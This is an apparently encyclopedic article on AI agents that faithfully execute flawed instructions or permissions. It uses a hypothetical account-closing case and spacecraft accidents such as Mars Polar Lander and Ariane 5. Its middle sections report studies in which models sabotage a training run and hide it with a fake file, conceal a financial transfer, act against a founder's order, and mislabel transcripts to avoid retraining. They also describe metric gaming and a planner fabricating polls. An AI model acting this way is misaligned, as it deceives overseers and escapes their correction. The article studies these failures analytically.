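# AI agents that faithfully carry out flawed instructions

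## What does it mean for an AI agent to carry out a flawed instruction faithfully?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to complete a task, for example by running commands or sending messages. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain databases. Agents can cause harm because the model makes mistakes, an attacker takes control, or the agent pursues aims that conflict with those of the people it works for. They can also cause harm when none of these happens, if someone writes a wrong instruction or grants too broad a permission and the agent acts as instructed and permitted.

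This kind of failure is easy to overlook because nothing breaks. The January 2026 version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the harms that agents can cause: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It presents all of them as results of malfunction, but an agent can cause most of them without malfunctioning, by correctly carrying out a wrong instruction.

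### Principal, authority and specification

The principal, a term from the law of agency, is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the American Law Institute's definition to AI agents. Under that definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. With software, one party still sets a task and its limits and the other acts within them, but the element of consent does not carry over.

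A single agent often has more than one principal. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the human user from the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and issues its credentials. A user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids. (They also count agents and tools as principals, since each has a place in the chain of accountability. Here the word covers only people and organisations.)

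Authority is everything that tells or allows an agent to act: instructions, standing policies, permissions and credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The definition is deliberately broad, and an agent can have one kind of authority without another. A credential determines what an agent is able to do, while an instruction concerns what the principal wants. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to delete files is not permission to delete them. Surapani and colleagues likewise require more than a valid credential. The right principal must have authorised the particular action, for the particular task, in the present context.

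Engineers have built tools to keep authority within bounds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that carry explicit limits, with cryptography that stops a grant from widening when one agent passes it to another. This mechanism preserves the original grant exactly, including any mistakes.

A specification states what a system should do and within what limits. In conventional software, access rules define exactly what the system permits. Agents, however, receive much of their authority in ordinary language, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, is ambiguous and depends on context. An agent's specification is also rarely in one place. It can include the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a company policy, the permission settings and the definition of a database column, and different people may have written each of them.

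Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, describes verification as checking whether a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?") and validation as checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). An agent that carries out a flawed instruction can pass verification and fail validation, which is one reason engineers treat reliability, or consistent performance to specification, as separate from safety.

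### An example: closing inactive accounts

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to close every customer account that has been inactive for 12 months. The agent checks the "activity" field in the customer database, which records only website log-ins. It finds and closes 8,000 matching accounts, including 1,600 that belong to customers who never log in but regularly deal with the company by phone.

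Every closure follows the rule, so a supervisor who compared the closed accounts with the activity field would find no errors, however many she checked. But one in five closed accounts belongs to an active customer. If she checked the phone records for ten closed accounts chosen at random, she would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one such customer (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A small sample can therefore reveal the error, but only if it is checked against a source outside the specification.

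The mistake in the activity field may be old. Suppose that for years the company had used the field only to choose who should receive a reminder email. Phone customers occasionally got a pointless message, and nobody complained. This is a latent specification error, a mistake that does no harm until circumstances make it matter. Here, a new task relied on the old definition, and a mistake that had only caused stray emails now caused a lost account.

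The agent executed the instruction faithfully, meaning that it did what the instruction said, stayed within its authority, and had no hidden aims. "Faithful" refers only to the instruction, and the problem was that the instruction differed from what the company really wanted. Calling the agent faithful is not praise, and whether a good agent should have stopped and asked is a separate question.

Some failures look similar but fall outside the definition. An agent that acts beyond its authority is overstepping, whether or not harm follows. In other cases, the principal wants the harm. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, use the term "harmful compliance" for a model following a request that is itself harmful. In one of their simulations, GPT-5.5, working on the laptop of a fictional company founder, sent investors a payout figure that his lawyer had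 not approved, and later removed the spreadsheet line showing a $35,000 transfer to him. The founder got what he asked for and had no wish to correct it, whereas the company in the account-closing example would have corrected its instruction at once if anyone had pointed out the error.

### Five kinds of flaw

An instruction or a permission can be wrong in several ways. The examples in the table are invented.

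| Kind of flaw | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The rule differs from what the principal wants. | A manager types a refund limit of $1,000 instead of $100, and the agent pays every claim up to $1,000. |
| Missing case | The rule suits the cases its author thought of but not another that it also covers. | An agent sends a cheerful renewal notice to every subscriber, including those who have died. |
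| Outdated premise | The rule rests on something that was once true. | An agent ships spare parts to a warehouse that closed in March. |
| Permissions wider than the task | The agent can do more than its job requires. | An agent that only has to read invoices can also pay them. |
| Conflicting instructions | No action satisfies all the rules at once. | One policy orders the agent to delete records after 90 days, and another orders it to keep anything relevant to a lawsuit. |

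*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers some of the same flaws. It sorts defects in prompts, the written inputs that direct a language model, along six dimensions, and includes missing constraints, conflicting instructions and false information. Its example of false information is a prompt that wrongly states that a function always returns a positive integer. The model "may faithfully use the false premise" and produce an answer that is logically consistent but factually wrong. The taxonomy also covers defects outside the five kinds, including malicious input, formatting errors and instructions, possibly good ones, that the model loses track of in a long session.

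It is hard for an author to see which cases an instruction misses. *Failure Modes and How to Diagnose Them*, a chapter in an online handbook for people who build agents, calls one common form the "Missing Invariant", an assumption so obvious to the author that they never wrote it down. A colleague in the same office would share the assumption, but an agent may have only the text.

Unlike the other kinds, an outdated premise could not have been found by a review on the day the rule was written, because the rule was right then. The same handbook calls this the "Frozen Context". Permissions can also become outdated. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre co-wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and of outdated lists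 of approved actions.

The same guidance gives two examples of permissions broader than the task requires: a calendar bot that can see all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An overly broad permission has no effect until an instruction uses the extra access, so it is a latent error almost by definition. The agencies describe an update agent that can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A careless employee who thought the logs were clutter could have made the same request with the same result, so the permission was a flaw even without an attacker.

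When instructions conflict, an agent can faithfully follow at most one of them, since obeying one means breaking another. Tian and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as unpredictable, because the model may favour one instruction or produce a muddled response in trying to satisfy both. The flaw in such instructions is that they have no order of priority.

The five kinds overlap, as the account-closing example shows. If the company has always served customers by phone, the activity field is based on a wrong rule, or perhaps a missing case. If it opened the phone line after someone had defined the field, the flaw is an outdated premise. The database looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Careful review of new definitions can catch a rule that was wrong from the start, but only reviewing old definitions will catch one that became wrong later.

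A flawed instruction can harm people who had no part in it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) attributes one class of unintended harm to a well-meaning operator who "misspecifies, misconfigures, or overscopes" an agent. Its example is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. That company can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it, so it cannot ask anyone to fix the problem.

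### The correction test

One way to decide whether a given harm belongs to this category is to ask whether it would disappear if someone corrected only the instruction and left the agent unchanged. This test is this reference's own, not an established method.

"Instruction" here means everything in the agent's authority, including permissions and database definitions. "Unchanged" means that the model, its tools and its way of working stay the same.

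In the account-closing example, the company could change the instruction to close only accounts that show neither a web log-in nor a phone contact in the past 12 months, and give the agent the phone records. The same agent would then close 6,400 accounts, and the 1,600 phone customers would keep theirs. A better agent given the old instruction and only the log-in data would still close the same 8,000 accounts, unless it happened to ask what the company means by activity.

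*Failure Modes and How to Diagnose Them* lists signs of a faulty specification that an engineer can check: the same specification produces the same problem on a second run, and different agents or models produce the same wrong output from it. A company could also test its instruction by running both versions on a copy of the database. Because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run, the result would often be a change in how frequently the harm occurs rather than a plain yes or no.

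The test needs one restriction, or it will return "yes" far too often, because after an accident almost anyone can write the sentence that would have prevented it. If an agent misreads a clear instruction, extra warnings might have prevented the misreading even though the instruction was not at fault. A correction should therefore count only if it removes something that a competent reader, knowing what the principal wanted, would recognise as an error. This takes judgement, and people will sometimes disagree, but other cases are easy. When a user asks an agent only to suggest which emails to delete, and it deletes them, the request contains no error to correct.

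The case is harder if the agent opens each customer's file to write a closing letter, and 1,600 of the files contain a note of a recent phone call. Correcting the instruction would still save those accounts, but so would correcting the agent, since one that took account of the notes could have paused and asked the company what to do. The harm therefore required both the bad definition and an agent that continued despite the evidence.

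The handbook's diagnostic question is whether a perfectly competent agent, executing the specification exactly as written, would have produced the right outcome. The answer is no in both of these versions, because "exactly as written" leaves no room for stopping to ask. The question correctly places the fault in the specification, but it doesn't show that stopping to ask was a second opportunity to prevent the harm.

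In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, evaluators count a harm against the agent only if the request was benign and realistic and left a reasonable safe path. They don't count it if the request demanded the harm, or implied it so strongly that the agent had no reasonable choice. By that standard, the original account closures would probably not count against the agent. The version with the phone notes probably would, because the agent could safely have asked and the files gave it a reason to ask.

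Even then, the right repair to the agent depends on why it carried on. Lynch and colleagues ask whether a model that complied with a harmful request failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead, and they argue that these call for different safeguards. Similarly, an agent that overlooked the phone notes needs to get better at relating what it reads to the task. If its reasoning mentioned the notes and it closed the accounts anyway, it instead needs a rule, or a disposition, to stop when the evidence contradicts the instruction. The company would still have to correct the activity field, because the next agent to use it may never open the files.

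## Is this different from an agent with the wrong goals?

The company's 1,600 phone customers could have lost their accounts in other ways. If training had given the agent a misaligned goal of its own, such as a high count of completed closures, it might have noticed the phone customers, closed their accounts anyway and left them out of its report. The agent would have been overstepping if the company had asked only for a list of inactive accounts and it had closed every account on the list.

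Specification gaming satisfies the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent told to reduce the number of inactive accounts to zero could write today's date into every log-in field. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a real case from the racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

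Specification gaming and faithful execution can both start from a badly stated goal. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the person who wrote the instruction watching the agent work. She would object to the false log-in dates at once, but she would see nothing wrong with the account closures, which she intended, until somebody told her about the phone calls.

| Failure | Where the error lies | Does the agent conceal anything? | Would more obedience help? | Would monitoring for deception reveal it? |
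|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | In the agent's aims | Often, if openness would get it stopped | Yes | Yes, if the agent hides something |
| Specification gaming | In the stated goal, and in an agent that exploits the gap | Sometimes | Only obedience to the purpose, not to the letter | Only if the agent hides its method |
| Overstepping | In the agent's respect for its limits | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the agent hides the action |
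| Faithful execution of a flawed instruction | In the instruction or permission | No | No | No |

Agents that overstep their authority often do so openly. In one simulation, Lynch and colleagues gave twelve models the role of research agent at an AI company that was about to start a training run the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11, once by planting a file of zeros so that the training run appeared to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Ten of the twelve models never hid an intervention. The researchers were looking for scenarios that provoke this behaviour, so the counts are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use, but they show that an agent can exceed its authority without deceiving anyone.

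More obedience would have prevented all of those interventions, but it would not help the phone customers, because the agent was already obeying. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They focus on malicious users, but an agent that reliably follows malicious instructions will also follow careless ones.

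### Where existing classifications put the case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups risks by the kind of remedy they need. In misuse, a user deliberately directs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and systems interact to cause harm that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system.

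The account closures are a mistake in this scheme because nobody meant harm, the agent did not know about the phone customers, and one person could have prevented the damage by fixing the definition. But the category also covers cases without a flawed instruction. In the paper's example, an agent overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, which can happen without anyone writing a wrong instruction. The definitions also refer to what the developer intended, whereas a flawed instruction often comes from a customer who had no part in building the model.

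Shah and colleagues distinguish a mistake from misalignment by whether the system "knew", meaning whether the reason for the harm lay inside the system or in its surroundings. An AI system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. But they count as knowledge anything that researchers could in principle detect in the model's internal activity, even if the model could not put it into words. By that standard, the agent that reads notes of recent phone calls and closes the accounts anyway may be misaligned, even if it merely failed to connect the notes with its task.

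Shah and colleagues argue that misalignment can be assessed by examining the model alone, while assessing mistakes requires looking at the setting in which the model works. Their principle for dealing with misalignment, informed oversight, requires overseers to know everything the AI knew when it produced an output, and to judge the output correctly. They acknowledge that this would miss harms the AI did not know about. An overseer with perfect access to the account-closing agent's reasoning would find that it was sincerely trying to apply the rule.

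Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside for the rest of the paper because they consider it "relatively implausible" that a mistake alone could cause severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology. One of their reasons is that defences against adversaries should also stop mistakes. That seems doubtful for a flawed instruction, because it comes from the right person with valid credentials, so a defence against intruders would not block it. Their stronger reason is that ordinary safety engineering already keeps severe industrial accidents rare and should do the same for AI if organisations apply it.

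An older scheme divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its environment. An agent that does exactly what its instructions specify fits this description poorly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which covers technologies that "behave just as intended" and still do damage. But their example is the European railway system, whose interlocking schedules may have pushed governments towards the First World War, and correcting an instruction could not have removed that pressure.

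Their discussion of Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 comes closer to a case of flawed instructions, because the fault lay in something people had set. The car detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. But the engineers knowingly traded safety for appearance, under pressure to impress a new chief executive, whereas the account-closing company did not know it was taking a risk.

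Harm caused by carelessness is hard to classify as either misuse or accident. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm between the two. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, replies that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing. Similarly, a company can be negligent in writing an instruction that an agent then carries out faithfully.

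Gabriel's scheme, which concerns what an agent should be aligned with, fits best. He distinguishes the principal's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what the principal's behaviour shows), informed preferences (what the principal would want if rational and well informed), interests, and moral values. The account-closing agent satisfies the company's instruction but not its informed preferences. It is harder to tell whether the agent satisfies the company's expressed intentions, because the company intended both to close inactive accounts and to use the activity field to find them.

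The blog post *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?* applies Gabriel's scheme to an agent that published a defamatory attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, after he rejected its contribution. The agent's instruction file included the line "Don't stand down", and its operator said he had only wanted to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The post concludes that the agent was aligned with its instructions but not with its operator's intentions. This is generous to the agent, because an instruction to stand firm does not authorise publishing fabricated claims about a named person. The agent at least partly overstepped its instructions.

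Lynch and colleagues contrast harmful compliance with agentic misalignment, where a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. Faithfully carrying out a flawed instruction is closer to harmful compliance. In their experiments, harmful compliance generally occurred when the model failed to detect the harm. Misalignment occurred when the model detected the harm and then undermined its principal instead of openly refusing.

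Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents". The phrase suggests the present subject, but they mean something close to its opposite. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

Their industrial accidents are failures in which most of the error is variance, so the misbehaviour is unpredictable and serves no consistent goal. A flawed instruction produces bias instead. Suppose a phone customer's account should stay open, and each run scores 1 if the agent closes it and 0 if the agent leaves it open. An agent that closes the account on every run averages 1, and all of its error is bias. An unreliable agent that closes it on half its runs averages 0.5, so its squared bias and its variance are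 both 0.25.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over many attempts reduced variance but did not change bias. Comparing ten runs of the account-closing agent would therefore reveal no problem, because all ten would agree.

### The case against a separate category

The idea of a machine that does the wrong thing because someone gave it the wrong purpose is more than sixty years old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagines a machine trained on war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country really wants. It might win by those rules at the cost of national survival. He advised making certain,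 before relying on a machine that nobody can easily interrupt, that its purpose is the one people want.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named a related failure "perverse instantiation." *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, describes it as an AI doing what people ask, but in a destructive way they didn't foresee, because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request. For example, an AI asked to make people smile manipulates their facial muscles.

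Machine-learning researchers also speak of outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training objective that matches what its designers want. Hägele and colleagues express the idea by dividing bias in two. One part is the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other is the gap between that objective and the intended one. They worry that where developers specify objectives poorly, the second part would come to dominate as more capable models eliminate the other sources of error. (This is a conjecture. They believe that their own tasks had no meaningful misspecification, so their experiments do not test it.)

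A critic can therefore say that "faithful execution of a flawed instruction" is a new label for an old problem. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among researchers that agents should not follow instructions extremely literally, and he supports efforts to close the gap between instruction and intention. An agent that understood the company's intention would know that "inactive" means customers who have stopped dealing with the company. It would see that the activity field recorded only log-ins, and it would ask. On this view, the closures show that the agent was not aligned or capable enough, and calling it faithful gives it too much credit. The label could also be convenient for developers, who could blame their customers' wording for harm that a better agent would have prevented. And if agents keep getting better at working out what people mean, such cases may gradually disappear.

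### How well the replies hold up

Much of the historical point is correct. Wiener's bottle factory is an early example of the same failure. The machinery had no aims of its own and hid nothing, and the owner would have been content to watch it run until the bottles piled up. Bostrom's smiling example is different because, as the reading guide explains, the AI would know what people meant, but its goal is to produce smiles. Explaining the error to that AI changes nothing, whereas the account-closing agent stops when someone explains the error, because it has no stake in closing those accounts.

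Outer alignment is also a different problem, because it concerns the objective a developer sets in training, and the company in the example didn't train its agent. The agent could have had exactly the goals its developer wanted, including a disposition to do what customers ask, and it would still have closed the accounts.

The claim that an aligned agent would have noticed is harder to answer, but it assumes that there was something to notice. Wiener observed that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who lacks the information to know when to stop it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because they send back no signal of his body's position. An agent with good intentions but no phone records is in a similar position. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sees only digital medical records and may decide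 badly because it misses important information that clinicians often pass on by talking to each other.

This reply covers fewer cases than it first appears to. A field that records only log-ins is a clue, and a careful agent might ask whether customers deal with the company in other ways. Researchers use formal models of obedience to study when such a question is worth asking. The more records an agent can read, the fewer flaws will be hidden from it. The reply fails altogether in the version with the phone notes, where the critic is right to count the harm against the agent as well as the instruction.

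But asking might not have saved the accounts. Suppose the agent asks whether "activity" means website log-ins, and a manager who has forgotten about the phone line says yes. Her instruction now matches her intention, but both are wrong. Gabriel writes that intentions, "even if clearly expressed, may be faulty", and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that preferences can also be misinformed.

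An agent oversteps when it acts against what the manager has just confirmed because of its own theory of what she would want if she knew all the facts. This is a problem for a critic who says that the agent should follow her informed preferences. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case, an AI city planner that thinks people would agree with its plan "if they knew better", and so fabricates polls and hides complaints. Lynch and colleagues saw a milder form when they simulated a founder misleading his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 passed information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and, after the founder had told it to stop, warned the investors itself. In some other runs, it recognised the fraud and refused to continue.

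An agent can also tell the manager what it knows and leave the decision to her, which is the obvious course when it knows something she doesn't. If it has no such knowledge, aligning it more closely with her intentions only reproduces her error.

The remedies differ too. A developer can correct a misaligned model with further training, and every customer then gets the improvement. A company corrects its activity field by editing a definition, but this doesn't help other companies with bad definitions. Agents that are better at spotting doubtful instructions would help all these companies at once. This is the critic's best argument, and the distinction is no reason not to build such agents. But training cannot give an agent a fact that is missing from everything it can read, so somebody still has to check whether the instruction fits the actual situation.

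If the remedy depends on the kind of failure, people need to tell the kinds apart, and the correction test alone is not always enough. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused in every transcript, so the right label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. A stricter definition of non-compliance cut the figure to 6.7%, although many of the remaining responses were refusals to give a label. The drop could mean that the original wording was the problem.

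But the researchers also kept the original definition and reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would now count against a transcript in training. Wrong labels fell to 16.7%. Since the definition hadn't changed, most of the errors must have come from the model's preference about what the label would do. An agent that is only carrying out a bad instruction should make the same error whether or not it prefers the result. Someone who suspects a flawed instruction can therefore correct it and see whether the harm disappears. They can then restore the instruction, change what the agent would be helping to bring about, and see whether the harm comes back.

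## How often do systems cause harm while doing exactly what was specified?

Engineers encountered this kind of failure in ordinary software long before AI agents existed. They have documented individual accidents in great detail, but have had much less success counting how often a faulty specification is to blame.

### Reliability and safety

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. Only reliability is defined in terms of a specification, so a system can have either property without the other. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. A system with unreliable parts can still be safe if its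 designers make sure that a breakdown leaves it in a harmless state.

Making a system safer sometimes makes it less able to do its job. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if it let only its most experienced pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but then it could not train anyone for combat.

The distinction matters because the usual way to improve reliability is to improve or duplicate the parts, which does nothing about harm that arises while every part works. Leveson and colleagues argue that two well-known theories of accidents confuse the two properties. They use the Zeebrugge ferry disaster to illustrate the difference. Different people had made decisions about the ship, harbour, cargo and timetable. Each decision could look correct on its own, but nobody knew how they would combine.

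### Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, had no data from the descent, so JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives only a probable cause and does not rule out others. Its review board nevertheless had "little doubt" about what had happened:

1. About 1,500 metres above the surface, the lander's three legs swung out. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the jolt of deployment made the sensors signal contact for a moment. In tests, the false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
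2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two. The software then stored a touchdown for that leg.
3. The false signal died away, but no line of the program reset the stored value.
4. About a minute later, at a height of 40 metres, the radar reading enabled the engine shutdown. The software first checked for sensors that were stuck on. The sensor was now correctly showing no contact, so it passed.
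5. With a stored touchdown, a sensor marked as good and the shutdown enabled, the software cut the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and hit the ground at about 22 (50 miles per hour).

A touchdown signal from one leg was enough to shut down the engines, because they had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real landing or the lander might tip over. Engineers fixed the program for the next lander with one line that reset the stored value.

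Leveson and colleagues write that Mars Polar Lander's legs, engines and software all performed as their requirements specified. The software did meet its own specification, but it arguably violated the requirements for the whole spacecraft. JPL found that those requirements prohibited use of the touchdown sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height engineers later changed to 40. This requirement was meant to guard against false signals, although it did not say so. When engineers turned the system requirements into a software specification, they carried over the neighbouring ones but left this one out. The software then acted on a reading taken far above the permitted height.

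The engineers tested the software against its stated requirements. This requirement was no longer among them, so they did not run the check that would have exposed the omission.

Engineers had other chances to find the error. A test of the legs in June 1997 recorded the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent when the touchdown code was reviewed two weeks later. In June 1998 a team deployed the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing. The team fixed the wiring and did not repeat the deployment. Shortly before the landing, a group of more than 50 senior specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software convinced them that this risk was under control. The error was found when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown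 button too early. He released it at once, but the engines later cut out anyway.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units ran software from Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the unit before launch but kept running for some 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, which had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function to run after lift-off.

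Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than its predecessor. A value related to that speed grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format, which caused an error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had failed and a backup could take over. But the backup was running the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

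The specification for the guidance units on Ariane 5 Flight 501 rested on an outdated premise. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) concluded that the units' supplier was "only following the specification given to it". The project partners had jointly agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification, and nobody tested the units against that trajectory.

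In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined these two losses and three others and found that in most cases the components had operated according to their specifications. The Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost ten weeks before the lander, is an example of the other kind of failure, in which the specification is right but isn't followed. According to *Testimony of Thomas Young*, the contractor supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric ones.

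### What the counts measure

Several researchers have counted how often related errors occur, but none measured exactly how often a system causes harm while meeting its specification.

Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering* cites a review by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) as attributing 40% of incidents in industrial process control to requirements. *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a summary of the HSE's booklet in the trade publication FMLink, lists inadequate specification as the primary cause of 15 of 34 incidents (44%), followed by changes made after the system entered service (20%). Rounding does not fully explain the difference, because Johnson and Holloway's breakdown uses categories such as hardware failures (26%) and software bugs (11%) that do not appear in FMLink's list.

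The evidence is old and limited. According to its web page, HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the 1995 edition's analysis of incidents unchanged and is mainly meant to raise awareness through case studies of preventable defects. Nothing suggests that the 34 incidents are a representative sample.

Individual cases can still be instructive. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm meant to warn a plant when it had lost its firefighting water supply. The alarm was built to detect low pressure. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent, as it was designed to.

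Two larger counts cover bug reports instead of accidents. Johnson and Holloway report that Vinter analysed more than 1,000 bug reports from seven projects that built software for embedded systems (computers inside other equipment) and traced 24% to requirements. The shares they list add up to 103%, so at least one is slightly off. Almost half of the requirements problems were misunderstandings, typically disagreements about what a requirement meant. Only 19% of the requirements problems were missing constraints, the closest match to a missing case, and these made up less than 5% of all the bug reports. Beizer had earlier classified more than 16,000 bug reports from software projects funded by the US government and attributed only 8% to requirements.

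*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 87 errors in the software of the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in that of Galileo. All had potentially serious consequences, and testers found them before the software went into use. For each one, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human error behind it, and the weakness in the development process that had made the human error likely. In about half the errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), a function was present but did not do what was specified, often because a programmer had misunderstood a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from failing to recognise what was required.

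Lutz also repeated Leveson's list of assumptions that often prove false in control software. One was that engineers can realistically predict the conditions in which the software will run, and the example was transients, or brief false signals. Lutz wrote this six years before the Mars Polar Lander was lost.

A newer count, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nearly all in aerospace. In 85% of them, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so no software crash alerted anyone. In 40%, extra code could have prevented the problem, and Prokop treats such missing code as roughly equivalent to a missing requirement. Errors in stored data or operators' commands, the nearest equivalents of an AI agent's settings and instructions, accounted for 27%. Prokop remarks that the software arguably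 "performed exactly as programmed" in all 55 incidents. But a program can contain mistakes that nobody specified, so the specifications were not necessarily wrong in every case.

### The hindsight objection

Johnson and Holloway doubt that such shares mean much. The hindsight that makes the correction test return "yes" too easily also affects accident investigators. They are tempted to reason that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so they must have missed a requirement. By this reasoning almost any accident is a requirements failure. Johnson and Holloway quote one analyst who repeats a claim that requirements errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems and attributes it to a JPL study that "has become folklore".

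Their own example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine a few minutes after take-off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two channels, so that one could take over from the other, but both had failed. In one channel, the designers had filled unused memory with ones. Some of these flipped to zeros, and the software's integrity checks failed. An investigator could call this a requirements error, since the designers had made a wrong assumption about the memory's operating conditions. But the engine would have kept running if the other channel had worked, and that channel had cracked solder joints. Both channels used the same type of resistor, which made them vulnerable to the same changes in temperature. Less than three weeks later, the aircraft's left engine also lost power, and inspectors found cracked joints in both channels of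 its controller. An investigator who had stopped at the requirements error would have changed the memory pattern without fixing the cracked joints.

Johnson and Holloway also argue that the shares depend on the categories. They think it unlikely that US government projects were three times better at requirements than the companies Vinter studied. They believe the difference arose because Beizer sorted bugs into several dozen categories and Vinter into nine. They did not test this by reclassifying either set of reports, but the labels given to the Ariane 5 failure vary widely even though the facts are not in dispute. The inquiry board called it a software design error. The analyst who repeated the 90% figure considered it a requirements error, while Prokop classifies it as a programming error with no missing code. *The Ariane Flight Failure* rejects both software specification and software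 design as the cause, and blames how engineers captured the whole rocket's requirements and designed its computing system.

### What survives

The objection seriously limits what the percentages can show. The figures from 8% to 44% count different things: industrial incidents, ordinary bugs, dangerous errors caught before flight and aerospace mishaps. Averaging them would be meaningless, and they don't provide a rate for AI agents.

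It applies much less to the best-documented accidents. The requirement missing from the Mars Polar Lander's software specification was in a document from September 1996, and anyone who had compared the two could have seen that a sentence was missing. The Ariane partners knew that their new rocket would fly a different path from its predecessor. In both cases, people working on the project had information that contradicted the specification before the accident.

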